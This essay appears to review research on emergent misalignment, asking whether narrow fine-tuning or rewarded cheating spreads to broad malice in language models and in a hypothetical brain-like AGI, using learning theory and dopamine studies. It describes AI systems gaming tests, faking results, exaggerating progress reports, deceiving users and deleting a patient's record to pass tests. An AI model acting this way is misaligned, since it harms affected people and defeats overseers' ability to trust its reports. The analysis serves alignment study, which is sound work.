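*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an attempt to change the characters a model learns to imitate, by filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data or adding more of it. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no version of the pretraining data consistently helped. This counts against the idea that stories about evil AIs cause the spread, but the models had presumably still read about plenty of evil people.

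### A general lesson may be easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it can learn to give bad advice on any subject. Both lessons fit the training examples, but the general one doesn't require the model to represent where medicine ends.

The 2026 conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the general and narrow solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general one, and different harmful datasets led to the same internal representation of it. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss (a better fit to the training data), and more stable, holding up better when the researchers perturbed it. Experts in a pre-registered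 survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so intuitions about which solution a network will learn more easily aren't very reliable here.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong candidates, though they might have missed one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of a trained behavior inside its training domain largely predicts the rate outside it. On a suitable scale, the two rates fall near a single straight line, even across different families of models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along this line, reducing the spread only by making the model learn the behavior less well. But fine-tuning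 only the later layers of the network made unsafe behavior spread less while the model still learned it well. This suggests that much of the spread depends on earlier layers, which many behaviors may share.

The efficiency explanation doesn't have to mention characters, so it might apply to any network. But *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that the general solution is more influential in the pretraining distribution, which means roughly that it makes more difference on the kind of text the model first learned from. The general solution may be so easy to learn because pretraining had already built most of it. If so, the efficiency and character explanations describe the same event in different terms, and an agent with a different training history might find a different solution easy to learn.

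### Something may break

A LessWrong post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes that the fine-tuning destroys the controls OpenAI added to GPT-4o and returns it to something more like a raw text predictor. When a copy of the insecure-code model trained for the post was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it replied that it would make "kindness and understanding mandatory". It also spoke "as a Muslim" to a Muslim user, as if continuing her text instead of answering her. When the ordinary GPT-4o was asked to guess whether various answers came from a person or a machine, it rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human.

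Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, replied that the post should have made the comparison with the control models. Fine-tuning on secure code also makes GPT-4o less coherent, but doesn't make it misaligned. The post acknowledges this, and also that its hypothesis doesn't explain why training on sinister number sequences causes misalignment too.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that what deteriorates is the ability to simulate distinct and consistent characters. They asked models to fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. "Susceptibility" measures how much the answers vary from one character to another, and "robustness" measures how consistent they are for the same character. Across four large models, fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by 55% on average and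 reduced robustness by 65%. Secure code left susceptibility about where it was and reduced robustness only partly. (The earlier benchmark behind these measures, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), attributes robustness mainly to post-training, so a loss of robustness may itself be damage to that stage.)

When the insecure-code models played no character, their answers clustered toward the top of the scale. The original models didn't answer like that even when they played toxic characters. This doesn't fit well with the view that fine-tuning simply replaces a good character with a bad one. Costa and Vicente don't reject the character explanation, but they think fine-tuning may both make the Assistant darker and degrade the model's other characters.

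Other evidence makes it unlikely that breakdown fully explains the misalignment. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two smaller models on answers written in the voice of an evil character. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, yet their scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, hardly changed. Training on incorrect advice lowered the scores but produced almost no misalignment. So a model can become malicious without becoming incompetent. But because the experiment trained the evil character directly, it can't show how training on bad code would lead to malice.

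Recovery is also easy, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't destroy a model's safety training. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment from Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. This evidence is uncertain, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), recovery also looked almost immediate at first, but much of the effect came from a difference in response length.

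### Byrnes's argument from the absence of imitation

Byrnes makes the case that brain-like AGI would differ from language models most fully in *Foom & Doom 2*. Applied to emergent misalignment, it goes roughly like this:

1. Pretraining turns observations of human behavior directly into the model's own behavior.
2. Brains don't learn that way, and a brain-like AGI wouldn't either.
3. What such an AGI observes about people therefore changes its beliefs, not its desires.
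4. So it has no stock of imitated characters for reward to select from.

Byrnes himself uses the first three steps to argue that a brain-like AGI would not be nice by default. The fourth step extends the same reasoning to bad characters.

The first step is that training a language model on a passage whose next letter is "a" makes it more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because this doesn't happen when a person watches someone else. A person's brain predicts sights and sounds, but it acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no straightforward way to translate those predictions into commands.

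For the third step, Byrnes asks us to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed wait in a queue for a few minutes and get ice cream, without anyone minding. This shows us that we could join the queue too and what would happen if we did, but it gives us no reason to join unless we already like ice cream. Learning what Ahmed wants doesn't change this, because we can understand someone's desires without sharing them, as a hunter understands an animal's. Most people would also react to Ahmed's feelings, such as by pitying him if he looks sad, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that a brain-like AGI would lack unless programmers put them in.

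The coding agent could therefore read every crime novel and learn how criminals talk, what they want and which of them get caught, without forming a habit of acting like one. If it later earned reward for cheating on a test, the reward would have no such habit to strengthen.

### Testing the argument

The first step is the least controversial for today's models. Byrnes estimates that imitation is 99% of the explanation for a language model's competent behavior. In his example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all of its reinforcement learning, so pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten. He admits that the numbers are somewhat made up. Marks and colleagues are much more inclined to see characters in AI systems, but they agree with him about systems trained by reward alone. They note that networks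 have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, and that any agency these networks have can't be based on characters, because they never learned any.

An obvious objection to the second step is that people imitate each other all the time. Byrnes replies that they do so because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but less likely if someone you despise does. He argues from everyday cases, not experiments, so some human imitation may be more automatic than he thinks. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that seeing a behavior, or even being able to predict it, is not enough to make someone adopt it, which is hard to deny.

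An AGI could also want to imitate people. If copying experienced programmers helps the coding agent pass its tests, it will learn to copy them. It would presumably copy only the methods that work, so this wouldn't give it a villain's whole personality. But its developers could make resembling people rewarding in itself, perhaps hoping to make the AGI humane. The agent might then take on whole personalities, including bad ones.

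*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* sketches another theory of the brain, in which each layer predicts its input, including the person's own movements, and the lowest layer turns predictions about muscle tension into movement. On this view, people act partly by predicting themselves, which makes the contrast with language models less sharp. But the author admits to being confused about much of this. Even in this sketch, the brain adjusts its predictions about itself to fit a separate model of its goals, which it builds from reward.

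I find the third step more vulnerable.

 

Suppose the coding agent has learned from its reading that people who lie also tend to steal, and then notices that it has been deceiving its test programs. Its world model includes the agent itself, so it may conclude that it is the sort of agent that steals. A language model acts by producing what it predicts, so if it predicts that the Assistant will steal, the Assistant probably will. For the coding agent, the prediction is only a belief. Its planner would still have to come up with a theft, and its value function would have to rate the plan highly.

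An agent's beliefs about itself can still affect its plans. Someone who is sure he will break his diet by the weekend has less reason to refuse cake on Wednesday. Likewise, an agent that expects to cheat again, and to be caught eventually, has less reason to protect its reputation for honesty now. Misbehavior could spread this way without imitation, but only to acts whose value depends on what the agent will do later, so the agent would gain no reason to hurt a stranger. The belief "I am a cheat" might have wider effects if the agent found it rewarding to live up to its self-image, and whether it would depends on whether it has something like human social rewards. And if the world model represents lying and stealing as much the same thing, the value learned for one could spread to the other without the agent thinking of itself as a character.

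### Spread in a model that never read human text

If misbehavior can spread without characters, the fourth step could be true and still not matter much. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on an artificial language with no meaning and no people in it.

Each prompt in this language describes a walk through a network of abstract steps, each written in symbols according to a small grammar. The "domain" determines which steps are available and how they connect, and the "task" determines which steps belong in the answer. Every task has two acceptable answers. In one task, for example, they are the last step of the walk and the first step. The researchers labeled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is better. They pretrained the model on all the domains and tasks,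 then trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain.

The misaligned answer spread to other domains. On the easiest task, its rate in those domains rose by 15 to 18 percentage points, regardless of how common misaligned answers had been in pretraining. On the hardest task, it rose by about 7 points when 32.5% of the pretraining examples were misaligned and by about 15 points when all of them were. The change spread further on tasks the model had learned well, possibly because the model handles them with computations that many domains share. The spread was much smaller when the task changed, even between similar domains. Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models, where misbehavior carried over more easily to a new topic than to a new kind of request.

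So a network needs neither human text nor characters for a narrow lesson to spread. But this spread depended on similarity, as value spread would, and was nothing like the leap from insecure code to hiring a hitman. The experiment may not have been able to produce such a leap, because the misaligned answers to different tasks may have had little in common except the researchers' label, unlike human misdeeds, which have a good deal in common. The experiment also used no reward, and the model had learned its answers by imitating examples, even if no human wrote them. It is therefore evidence that shared computations can be enough for some spread, but only indirect evidence about an agent with a value function.

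### Do characters survive more reinforcement learning?

Language models now get a growing share of their training from reward, so they may suggest what happens as imitation becomes less important. Marks and colleagues offer two reasons to think characters will persist. Later training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has, and adapting an existing character should be easier for a network than building a new agent from nothing, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals.

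They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up the later stages of training, and the evidence for it is already mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models apparently learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They are unsure what will happen to the second reason. The persona selection model did not seem to them to become a worse guide during 2025, when this later training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

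Byrnes expects the effects of reward to outweigh those of imitating human text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers selects for success by any means, and he thinks this replaces some of a model's ordinary human niceness with callous scheming. His evidence includes reports from heavy users that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. As he notes, these reports could also have a simpler explanation, which is that early training environments had bugs and rewarded cheating directly.

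*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument and is still pessimistic. No human text shows how a real superintelligence behaves, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate from the characters it had learned from human text. The essay argues that long training on programming and mathematics would push this extrapolation in a direction that human values would not. One commenter objected that the model would mostly keep the motives its training had reinforced, rather than suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do. Another pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

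Training could also preserve a model's characters without leaving them in control of its behavior. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If trainers reward the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The model would then mislead its users even though neither character lies. Rewarding deception therefore needn't make any character deceitful, and someone who examined only the characters would miss the deception.

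The reward experiments don't settle the dispute. The "bad boy persona" in o3-mini's reasoning suggests that characters survive at least as much reinforcement learning as o3-mini received. The models that discovered coding hacks on their own showed almost no sign of a bad character, but reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

### What carries over to a brain-like AGI

The character explanation mostly doesn't apply to a brain-like AGI. It is the best available account of the most striking results, in which a model trained on bad code or bad advice becomes broadly malicious, so we should expect less of that from such an AGI. But it would also have no kindly Assistant character to select, and on Byrnes's view nothing would make it nice in the first place. It could still become an opportunist, since that doesn't require a character.

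Persona-model collapse doesn't carry over either if the AGI doesn't act by simulating characters, because the collapse is a loss of the ability to keep those characters apart. The erosion of safety training might carry over as weakened aversion, which doesn't depend on the agent having read human text.

The efficiency explanation is the most likely to apply to a brain-like AGI. A learner that reuses its features may well find it easier to learn "fool the checker" than "fool the checker, but only on coding tests". But which general lessons are easy to learn depends on what the learner already represents, and the existing measurements come from models that learned their representations largely from human text. An agent that had mostly learned about software might find "exploit weak tests" easy to learn and "be evil" much harder, because it might not represent the acts we call evil as having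 much in common.

The penalty that produced narrow misalignment in language models also has a rough counterpart in an agent's rewards. An agent that is rewarded for cheating on tests but keeps being punished for lying to users has to learn the difference to predict its rewards correctly. Training only on coding tests would not force it to learn this.

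## How reward prediction errors spread value

Each time a reward surprises the coding agent, its learning algorithm divides the credit among the things the agent was doing and noticing at that moment. Credit given to a feature that also occurs elsewhere, such as breaking a rule, raises the value of other acts with that feature, while credit given to something peculiar to the coding test has no effect outside it. A simple learning rule shows how this division works and how a small change in training can alter the result.

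### The update rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a light or a sound predicts food or a shock. It treats a situation as a set of features, each with a weight, and has three steps:

1. The predicted value V is the sum of the weights of all the features that are active.
2. The prediction error is the reward received minus the prediction, r − V.
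3. Each active weight changes by the learning rate times the error, and the other weights stay as they are.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the Rescorla-Wagner model as by far the most influential learning model of its time. The model readily explains a result called blocking. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, even though the same outcome followed it. In the model, learning depends on prediction error, which the first cue had already brought to zero.

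Blocking suggests that the coding agent would learn most from cheating on tasks it expects to fail, because the reward then produces a large prediction error. Cheating on a task it reliably solves produces no error, since it already predicts the full reward. Golechha and colleagues chose programming problems that even a strong model rarely solved, which by this reasoning are close to ideal for teaching a model that cheating earns reward.

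In more complicated learners, including a brain-like AGI, a single error should still change the weight of many things at once, as it does under the simple rule. A brain-like AGI wouldn't literally add up a handful of weights, though, and even in animals and people, a sum doesn't always describe learning correctly. Soto, Gershman and Niv point out in *Explaining Compound Generalization in Associative and Causal Learning Through Rational Principles* that how learning carries over to a new combination of stimuli depends on several factors, including the type of stimuli.

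### A rewarded misdeed in numbers

Suppose the coding agent has to fix a hospital's booking program. It gets the tests to pass by deleting the record of a patient whose data makes the program crash. Nobody notices, the patient misses an appointment, and the agent receives a reward of 1. Three features are active: this task, undetected rule-breaking, and harm to a person. The agent has learned nothing yet about the first two, so their weights are 0, but earlier training has given harm a weight of −1.

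The agent therefore predicts −1 and receives 1, an error of 2. If the three learning rates are equal, all three weights rise by the same amount, and learning stops when they add up to 1. The weights are then 2/3 for the task, 2/3 for undetected rule-breaking and −1/3 for harm. Most of this change takes only a few repetitions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted value rises from −1 to −0.4 after one rewarded misdeed, and to just above zero after two.

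The agent then moves to a payroll program, where it could pass the tests by deleting an employee's record. The feature "this task" is absent, so the agent values deleting the record at 2/3 − 1/3, or +1/3. An agent that had earned its reward honestly on the booking program would still value the deletion at −1, so the difference of 4/3 comes entirely from the earlier rewarded misdeed.

Half of this rise comes from a weaker aversion to harm, and the other half comes from value spreading to undetected rule-breaking, which is now attractive in itself. Because that feature includes not being noticed, this could also be the start of learned opportunism. The agent is still averse to harm, so openly hurting someone in a new task has a value of −1/3, while a harmless violation that nobody notices has a value of +2/3.

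The example doesn't explain why an agent that valued the misdeed at −1 would commit it even once. It might have been exploring, or every other plan might have looked worse. An agent that disliked the misdeed strongly enough might never commit it, and then it would have no reward to learn from.

The result also depends heavily on the agent's other experiences and on which weights can change. The table shows where the weights settle under several conditions.

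| Condition | This task | Undetected rule-breaking | Harm to a person | Same misdeed in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rewarded misdeed | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the misdeed earns reward | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Honest work on the same task also earns 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| "This task" has four times the learning rate | 4/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| The misdeed yields −1 in other tasks | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
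| The weight on harm cannot change | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for honest bookings helps because it teaches the agent that the booking task is worth 1 however it gets done. The agent then credits less of the reward to the misdeed, although the misdeed's value outside the booking task still rises from −1 to 0.

The learning rates represent how much each feature stands out. Rescorla and Wagner gave more noticeable cues a larger share of each update, which explains why animals learn more about a loud tone than a faint light when both come before food. If the agent's world model has a lot of detail about the booking program and little about rules or patients, most of the credit stays with the program.

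When the same misdeed lowers the agent's reward by 1 in every other task, its value doesn't spread in the end. But the agent has to commit the misdeed in those tasks to learn this. The misdeed's value would probably rise first, and the agent would try it on the payroll program before learning that the lesson didn't apply there. The reward function must also penalize the harm, since by assumption no overseer noticed the rule-breaking.

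If the agent also earns 1 for honest work on the booking program, no set of three weights can fit all its experience. The task alone would have to be worth 1, the misdeed in other tasks −1, and the misdeed in this task 1, but 1 and −1 add up to 0. The agent needs a fourth feature, active only when this misdeed occurs in this task, with a weight of 1. So an agent that can represent such combinations can keep what it learns about the misdeed specific to this task, if its rewards favor doing so.

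Fixing the weight on harm stops the aversion from weakening, and the misdeed's value in a new task ends at 0 instead of +1/3. But the other weights then have to change more to eliminate the prediction error, so the weight on undetected rule-breaking ends at 1 instead of 2/3. Compared with an agent whose harm weight can change, this agent is more reluctant to harm people but more willing to break rules when nobody gets hurt.

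The misdeed's value in a new task also depends on how many features the agent uses to represent the booking task. With k separate features, equal learning rates and no other experience, that value settles at −1 + 4/(k + 2), which is +1/3 for one feature, 0 for two and −1/2 for six. An agent will transfer less of what it learned to other tasks if it notices many particulars of the situation where cheating was rewarded, and more if it describes what it did in several general terms, such as deceiving, taking a shortcut and disobeying.

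Those terms have to come from the agent's world model. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that credit can only go to concepts the agent already has, and that it goes to whatever the agent believes caused the reward. If a woman called Tessa punches you and you mistake her for her identical twin Jessa, you will be nervous around Jessa. Similarly, suppose the coding agent made an honest change to the program just before it deleted the record. If it believes the honest change made the tests pass, it will learn to value making honest changes instead of deleting records, which makes its behavior harder for us to predict but is better for the patient.

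An agent may also learn a behavior before it learns the concept that describes it. If it learns to print expected answers before it has any concept of deception, that concept can't receive credit at the time. When the agent later sees the trick as a kind of deception, some of the value might pass to the new concept. Byrnes discusses a related problem he calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent rebuilds part of its world model and has to map its old values onto the new model. He thinks the outcome isn't obvious.

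### Rewards that come later

In most work, reward arrives some time after the act that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends the rule to sequences of events by changing the error to

r + γV(next) − V(now),

where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The intuition, as *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains it, is that if value suddenly increases and this was predictable, then the earlier moments were undervalued.

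Suppose the coding agent opens the test file, copies the expected answers into its program, runs the tests and receives a reward of 1. At first, only running the tests on the altered program gains value. The next time, copying the answers leads to a situation the agent already values, so a positive prediction error occurs before any reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of opening the file, copying the answers and running the tests eventually reach 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

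Opening a test file breaks no rule, but it has gained most of the value of the cheat. Value can therefore spread to an act because it came before the cheat, even if it doesn't resemble cheating. On a new project, the agent might look for the test file before it has any plan to cheat, and an observer would see this as thoroughness.

### The evidence from dopamine

The comparison with brains is based largely on dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques behave very much like the temporal-difference error. These neurons fired more when the animal received an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive, and their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward did. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in those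 experiments behaved this way.

The timing of dopamine activity fits as well. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, when a reward is delayed, activity dips at the moment the animal expected it, then bursts when it arrives. In some tasks, small signals also move backward during learning, from the reward toward the cue.

These are correlations, but there is also causal evidence. Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored. An artificial error signal was apparently enough to make them assign credit to a cue that added no information about the reward.

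Dudhabhate and Costa also describe findings that the standard temporal-difference theory can't explain. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and many carry signals that don't look like reward prediction errors. Some respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, although the value hasn't changed. Dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward, which is harder to reconcile with a signal that is only about value. They think researchers will either improve the theory considerably or abandon it. In *Learning to Express Reward Prediction Error-like Dopaminergic Activity Requires Plastic Representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2023) argue that some of the theory's predictions conflict with experiments and that its usual way of representing time is implausible.

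Several groups suggest that the brain has multiple value functions rather than one, each served by different dopamine neurons. If a brain-like AGI worked like this, misbehavior might spread less, because a reward for passing tests could raise the value of cheating in one value function without changing the aversion to harm in another. The AGI would then resemble the agent whose weight on harm cannot change. But engineers needn't copy this feature of the brain. Temporal-difference learning with a single value function works well in machines, whether or not it is the right theory of dopamine.

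### Similar things share value

The features in the booking example were either present or absent, but real situations can be more or less similar. Experiments with people show how value spreads less as the similarity decreases.

In *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, Kahnt and Tobler (2016) taught 46 people that one striped pattern paid 20 cents half the time and another never paid. The patterns differed only in tilt, one at 39° and the other at 51°. The next day, the researchers showed them 15 other tilts between 17° and 73°, without feedback, and asked whether each was the rewarded pattern, the unrewarded one or neither. The answers formed a bell-shaped curve around the rewarded tilt.

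To explain this curve, Kahnt and Tobler used a model in which the predicted reward for a pattern combines what the person has learned about all similar patterns, with more weight on the closest. *How glitter relates to gold* (Kahnt, Park and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study with the same kind of task, used a model in which each prediction error directly updates the value of similar stimuli. That model also predicted a gradient of activity in the striatum, a region that receives many dopamine signals.

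How fast value should fall off is less certain. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that generalization declines exponentially with psychological distance, the distance between two things as the learner represents them. In Kahnt and Tobler's data, a better fit was a Gaussian curve, which stays high close to the rewarded pattern and then drops more steeply. For misdeeds, the difference would matter most for acts far from the rewarded one, where an exponential curve leaves more value. But we can't use an experiment on tilted stripes to measure the distance between a faked test result and a forged prescription.

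The same experiment found that the width of the curve doesn't depend only on what people have learned. Before the second day's test, 25 participants took amisulpride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and the other 21 took a placebo. Both groups had learned equally well the day before. The model's estimate of the width was 17.6 for the amisulpride group and 24.6 for the placebo group. No single tilt showed a significant difference between the groups, so the finding depends on the overall shape of the curves. If it is right, two agents with identical reward histories could spread value by different amounts because of a setting unrelated to reward. Programmers might be able to choose that setting in a brain-like AGI.

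People in such studies may simply confuse similar patterns. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) tried to separate this confusion from the spread of value in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*. Participants saw flower-like shapes, some safe and some dangerous. Unless they pressed an escape button, a dangerous shape usually brought a painful electric shock (for 26 people in a laboratory) or a loss of 10 cents (for 482 people online). Pressing the button carried a small penalty, so it made sense to escape only from the dangerous shapes.

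Occasionally the researchers showed a new shape, similar to a dangerous one, that people could tell apart from it about 75% of the time. The laboratory group escaped from these shapes on 22% of trials and the online group on 63%. The laboratory rate is about what would be expected if people escaped only when they mistook the new shape for the dangerous one. But models that included only such mistakes fitted people's choices worse than a model in which value also spread between shapes. Only the model with spreading value could explain why people treated new shapes differently depending on which side of the dangerous one they fell.

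The best model used separate generalization widths for bad outcomes and uneventful ones. In the laboratory group, the width was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for their absence, and the gap was similar in the online group. People generalized from bad outcomes to many similar shapes, but hardly at all from uneventful ones.

If a brain-like AGI learned in this way, punishing it for one violation would make it avoid many others, while getting away with one would weaken its aversion to few others. But the experiment offered no reward beyond avoiding losses, so it doesn't show whether a positive reward for cheating would spread as widely as a punishment or as narrowly as an uneventful outcome.

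Value can also spread between options that are linked by their chances of reward rather than by appearance. In *Generalization of value in reinforcement learning by humans* (Wimmer, Daw and Shohamy, 2012), people chose repeatedly among four options whose chances of reward rose and fell in pairs. They weren't told about the pairs. A model that let feedback on one option change the value of its partner explained both their choices and the activity in their striatum better than a standard model did.

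This sort of learning could connect misdeeds that look nothing alike. Suppose that faked tests and false progress reports both earn reward when supervision is lax. The coding agent could learn that the two tend to be rewarded at the same times. After a week of successful faked tests, it would then value false reports more highly, even if it hadn't tried one recently. Only the part of that value that didn't come from rewards for false reports would be spillover.

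### What contrast teaches

Animals often don't learn which part of a situation matters until they encounter a situation without it. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, reprints the abstract of a study in which pigeons learned to peck a green key with a parallelogram projected on it. Pigeons trained only with the parallelogram present changed their responding little when researchers later changed its orientation. Pigeons whose training also included trials without the parallelogram, when pecking earned nothing, responded more to some orientations than to others.

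The update rule gives a natural explanation. Without the unrewarded trials, the green key is present at every reward and shares the credit with the shape, so a pigeon will peck at a green key whatever is on it. The unrewarded trials remove the key's share. For the coding agent, the green key corresponds to whatever features its cheats share with everything else it does. As long as it works only on coding tests where cheating is rewarded, nothing removes the credit from these features. More practice can also narrow the response, at least for pigeons. *Learning-related shifts in generalization gradients for complex sounds* (Wisniewski, Church and Mercado, 2009) cites a 1960 experiment by Jenkins and Harrison, who found that pigeons trained with a tone generalized less to other tones as training went on.

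Contrast has a side effect called peak shift. In Bloomfield (1967), *A peak shift on a line-tilt continuum*, pigeons that learned to tell a vertical line from no line responded most to the vertical line. Pigeons that learned to tell it from a line at 45° responded most to a line that leaned the other way, which had never earned them a reward. Kahnt and Tobler found the same shift in people. The usual explanation is that reward raises the value of tilts near the rewarded one, and lack of reward lowers the value of tilts near the unrewarded one, so the combined value is highest just past the rewarded tilt, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

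So the act an agent values most could be more extreme than any that earned it reward. For example, users might reward progress reports that exaggerate slightly and give nothing for reports that admit a delay. If the agent represents reports on a scale of optimism, peak shift would make it prefer a report that exaggerates more than any rewarded one. A trainer who had seen only the rewarded reports would underestimate how much the agent might exaggerate.

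But people's peak shift may come from the rules they infer rather than from hills and dips. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2019), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, ran two experiments with colors, one on judging causes and one on learning to expect something unpleasant, and asked participants what rule they had inferred. The average response showed a peak shift. When the researchers grouped people by the rules they reported, the response rose steadily along the color scale in some groups and peaked in others. The shift apparently came from averaging people who had learned "the further this way, the more likely" with people who had learned "this color or something near it".

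The difference matters more for misdeeds than for colors. Of two agents rewarded for the same cheats, one might infer "this trick works" and the other "the more I cheat, the better I do". Value falls off on both sides of the trick under the first rule, but under the second it keeps rising beyond anything the agent has tried, so even a cheat very unlike the rewarded one can have high value. Lee and colleagues' participants received the same training and inferred different rules, so we should be cautious about predicting an agent's rule from its reward history alone.

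### Inferring that different rules apply

People also infer where a rule applies. Someone who learns that bluffing wins at poker doesn't usually conclude that it will go well at a job interview. In 2010, Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed that animals do something similar by grouping their experiences by hidden causes and learning separate associations for each group. If a tone stops predicting a shock after an animal moves to a new box, the animal may conclude that it is in a different kind of situation, keep the old association, and fear the tone again when it returns to the first box.

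In the booking example, the value of the misdeed in the payroll task depends on p, the agent's probability that the payroll task follows the same rule as the booking task. The misdeed yields 1 under that rule and −1 under the old rule, which applies otherwise, so its expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is positive only if p is above 1/2.

This account and the simple update rule predict different effects from large surprises. Under the simple rule, a more surprising reward moves every active weight more, so a sudden reward for a serious misdeed should do the most damage. An agent that infers hidden causes may also treat a very surprising reward as evidence of an unusual situation, and confine the lesson to that situation. It might learn much more general lessons from a long series of minor rewarded misdeeds that gradually get worse, because none of them would surprise it enough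 to make it treat the situation as unusual.

Human learning shows some signs of such inference. In a brain-imaging experiment by Renz and colleagues, 52 people learned a hidden structure that linked several sequences. When the rewards reversed, they had to revise the value of sequences they hadn't just experienced. A model that inferred hidden causes explained their performance best. *Generalizing to generalize* (Franklin and Frank, 2020) adds that people switch between reusing a past behavior as a whole and combining parts of several. A musician might use the hand movements of one instrument to play a different tune on another. By analogy, an agent could reuse a technique for fooling graders to pursue a quite different aim.

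All of this requires the agent to treat coding tests as a separate kind of situation, which its designers may not want. They will probably train it to carry skills from one task to the next, and the more they succeed, the higher p becomes.

### Agents trained only by reward

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied generalization in agents that learned from reward alone, without reading human text. They trained the agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

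This is called goal misgeneralization. In terms of the update rule, the coin and the end of the level were active together at every reward, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which one mattered. The result doesn't depend on characters, human text or imitation, so it supports the view that an agent trained by reward can learn a lesson that fits its training but goes wrong outside it.

The CoinRun result is much weaker evidence about broad misbehavior, because running past a coin harms nobody and the game has nobody to deceive. A proper test would need a world with several distinct kinds of misdeed, an agent rewarded for only one of them, and a matching agent rewarded only for honest play. Both agents would also need to understand that world well enough to represent what the misdeeds have in common, which would be hard for an agent that sees only a small screen of colored blocks.

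Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later looked inside a similar agent, a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, sometimes going to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They could partly redirect it by changing the parts of the network that tracked the cheese.

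### Values that belong to a context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values work in much this way. According to their shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the situations where they occurred. A toddler who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in front of her, but she doesn't acquire a general desire for reward. Over time she builds up many such influences on her decisions, called "shards". Each is active only in some contexts, and her behavior depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

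On this view, rewarding the coding agent for cheating would build a shard that becomes active in coding tests. If the agent also had a shard for being honest with users, that shard would remain and would guide its behavior whenever a user was present and there was no test. The update rule can represent this with features for particular combinations of task and act, like the fourth feature in the booking example. But shards stay narrow only if most of the credit goes to the combination, or if later experience corrects the credit given to other features. If the combination is one of four features with equal learning rates, it receives only a quarter of the credit, and half still goes to rule-breaking and harm in general.

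Byrnes expects continued learning to matter more than these early, local values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two processes that run throughout an agent's life. One updates its beliefs, as when you learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when you try a new activity and enjoy it. This second process keeps bringing the agent's desires closer to what the reward function rewards, so a value that reflects only the context of early training shouldn't last if it keeps conflicting with the reward.

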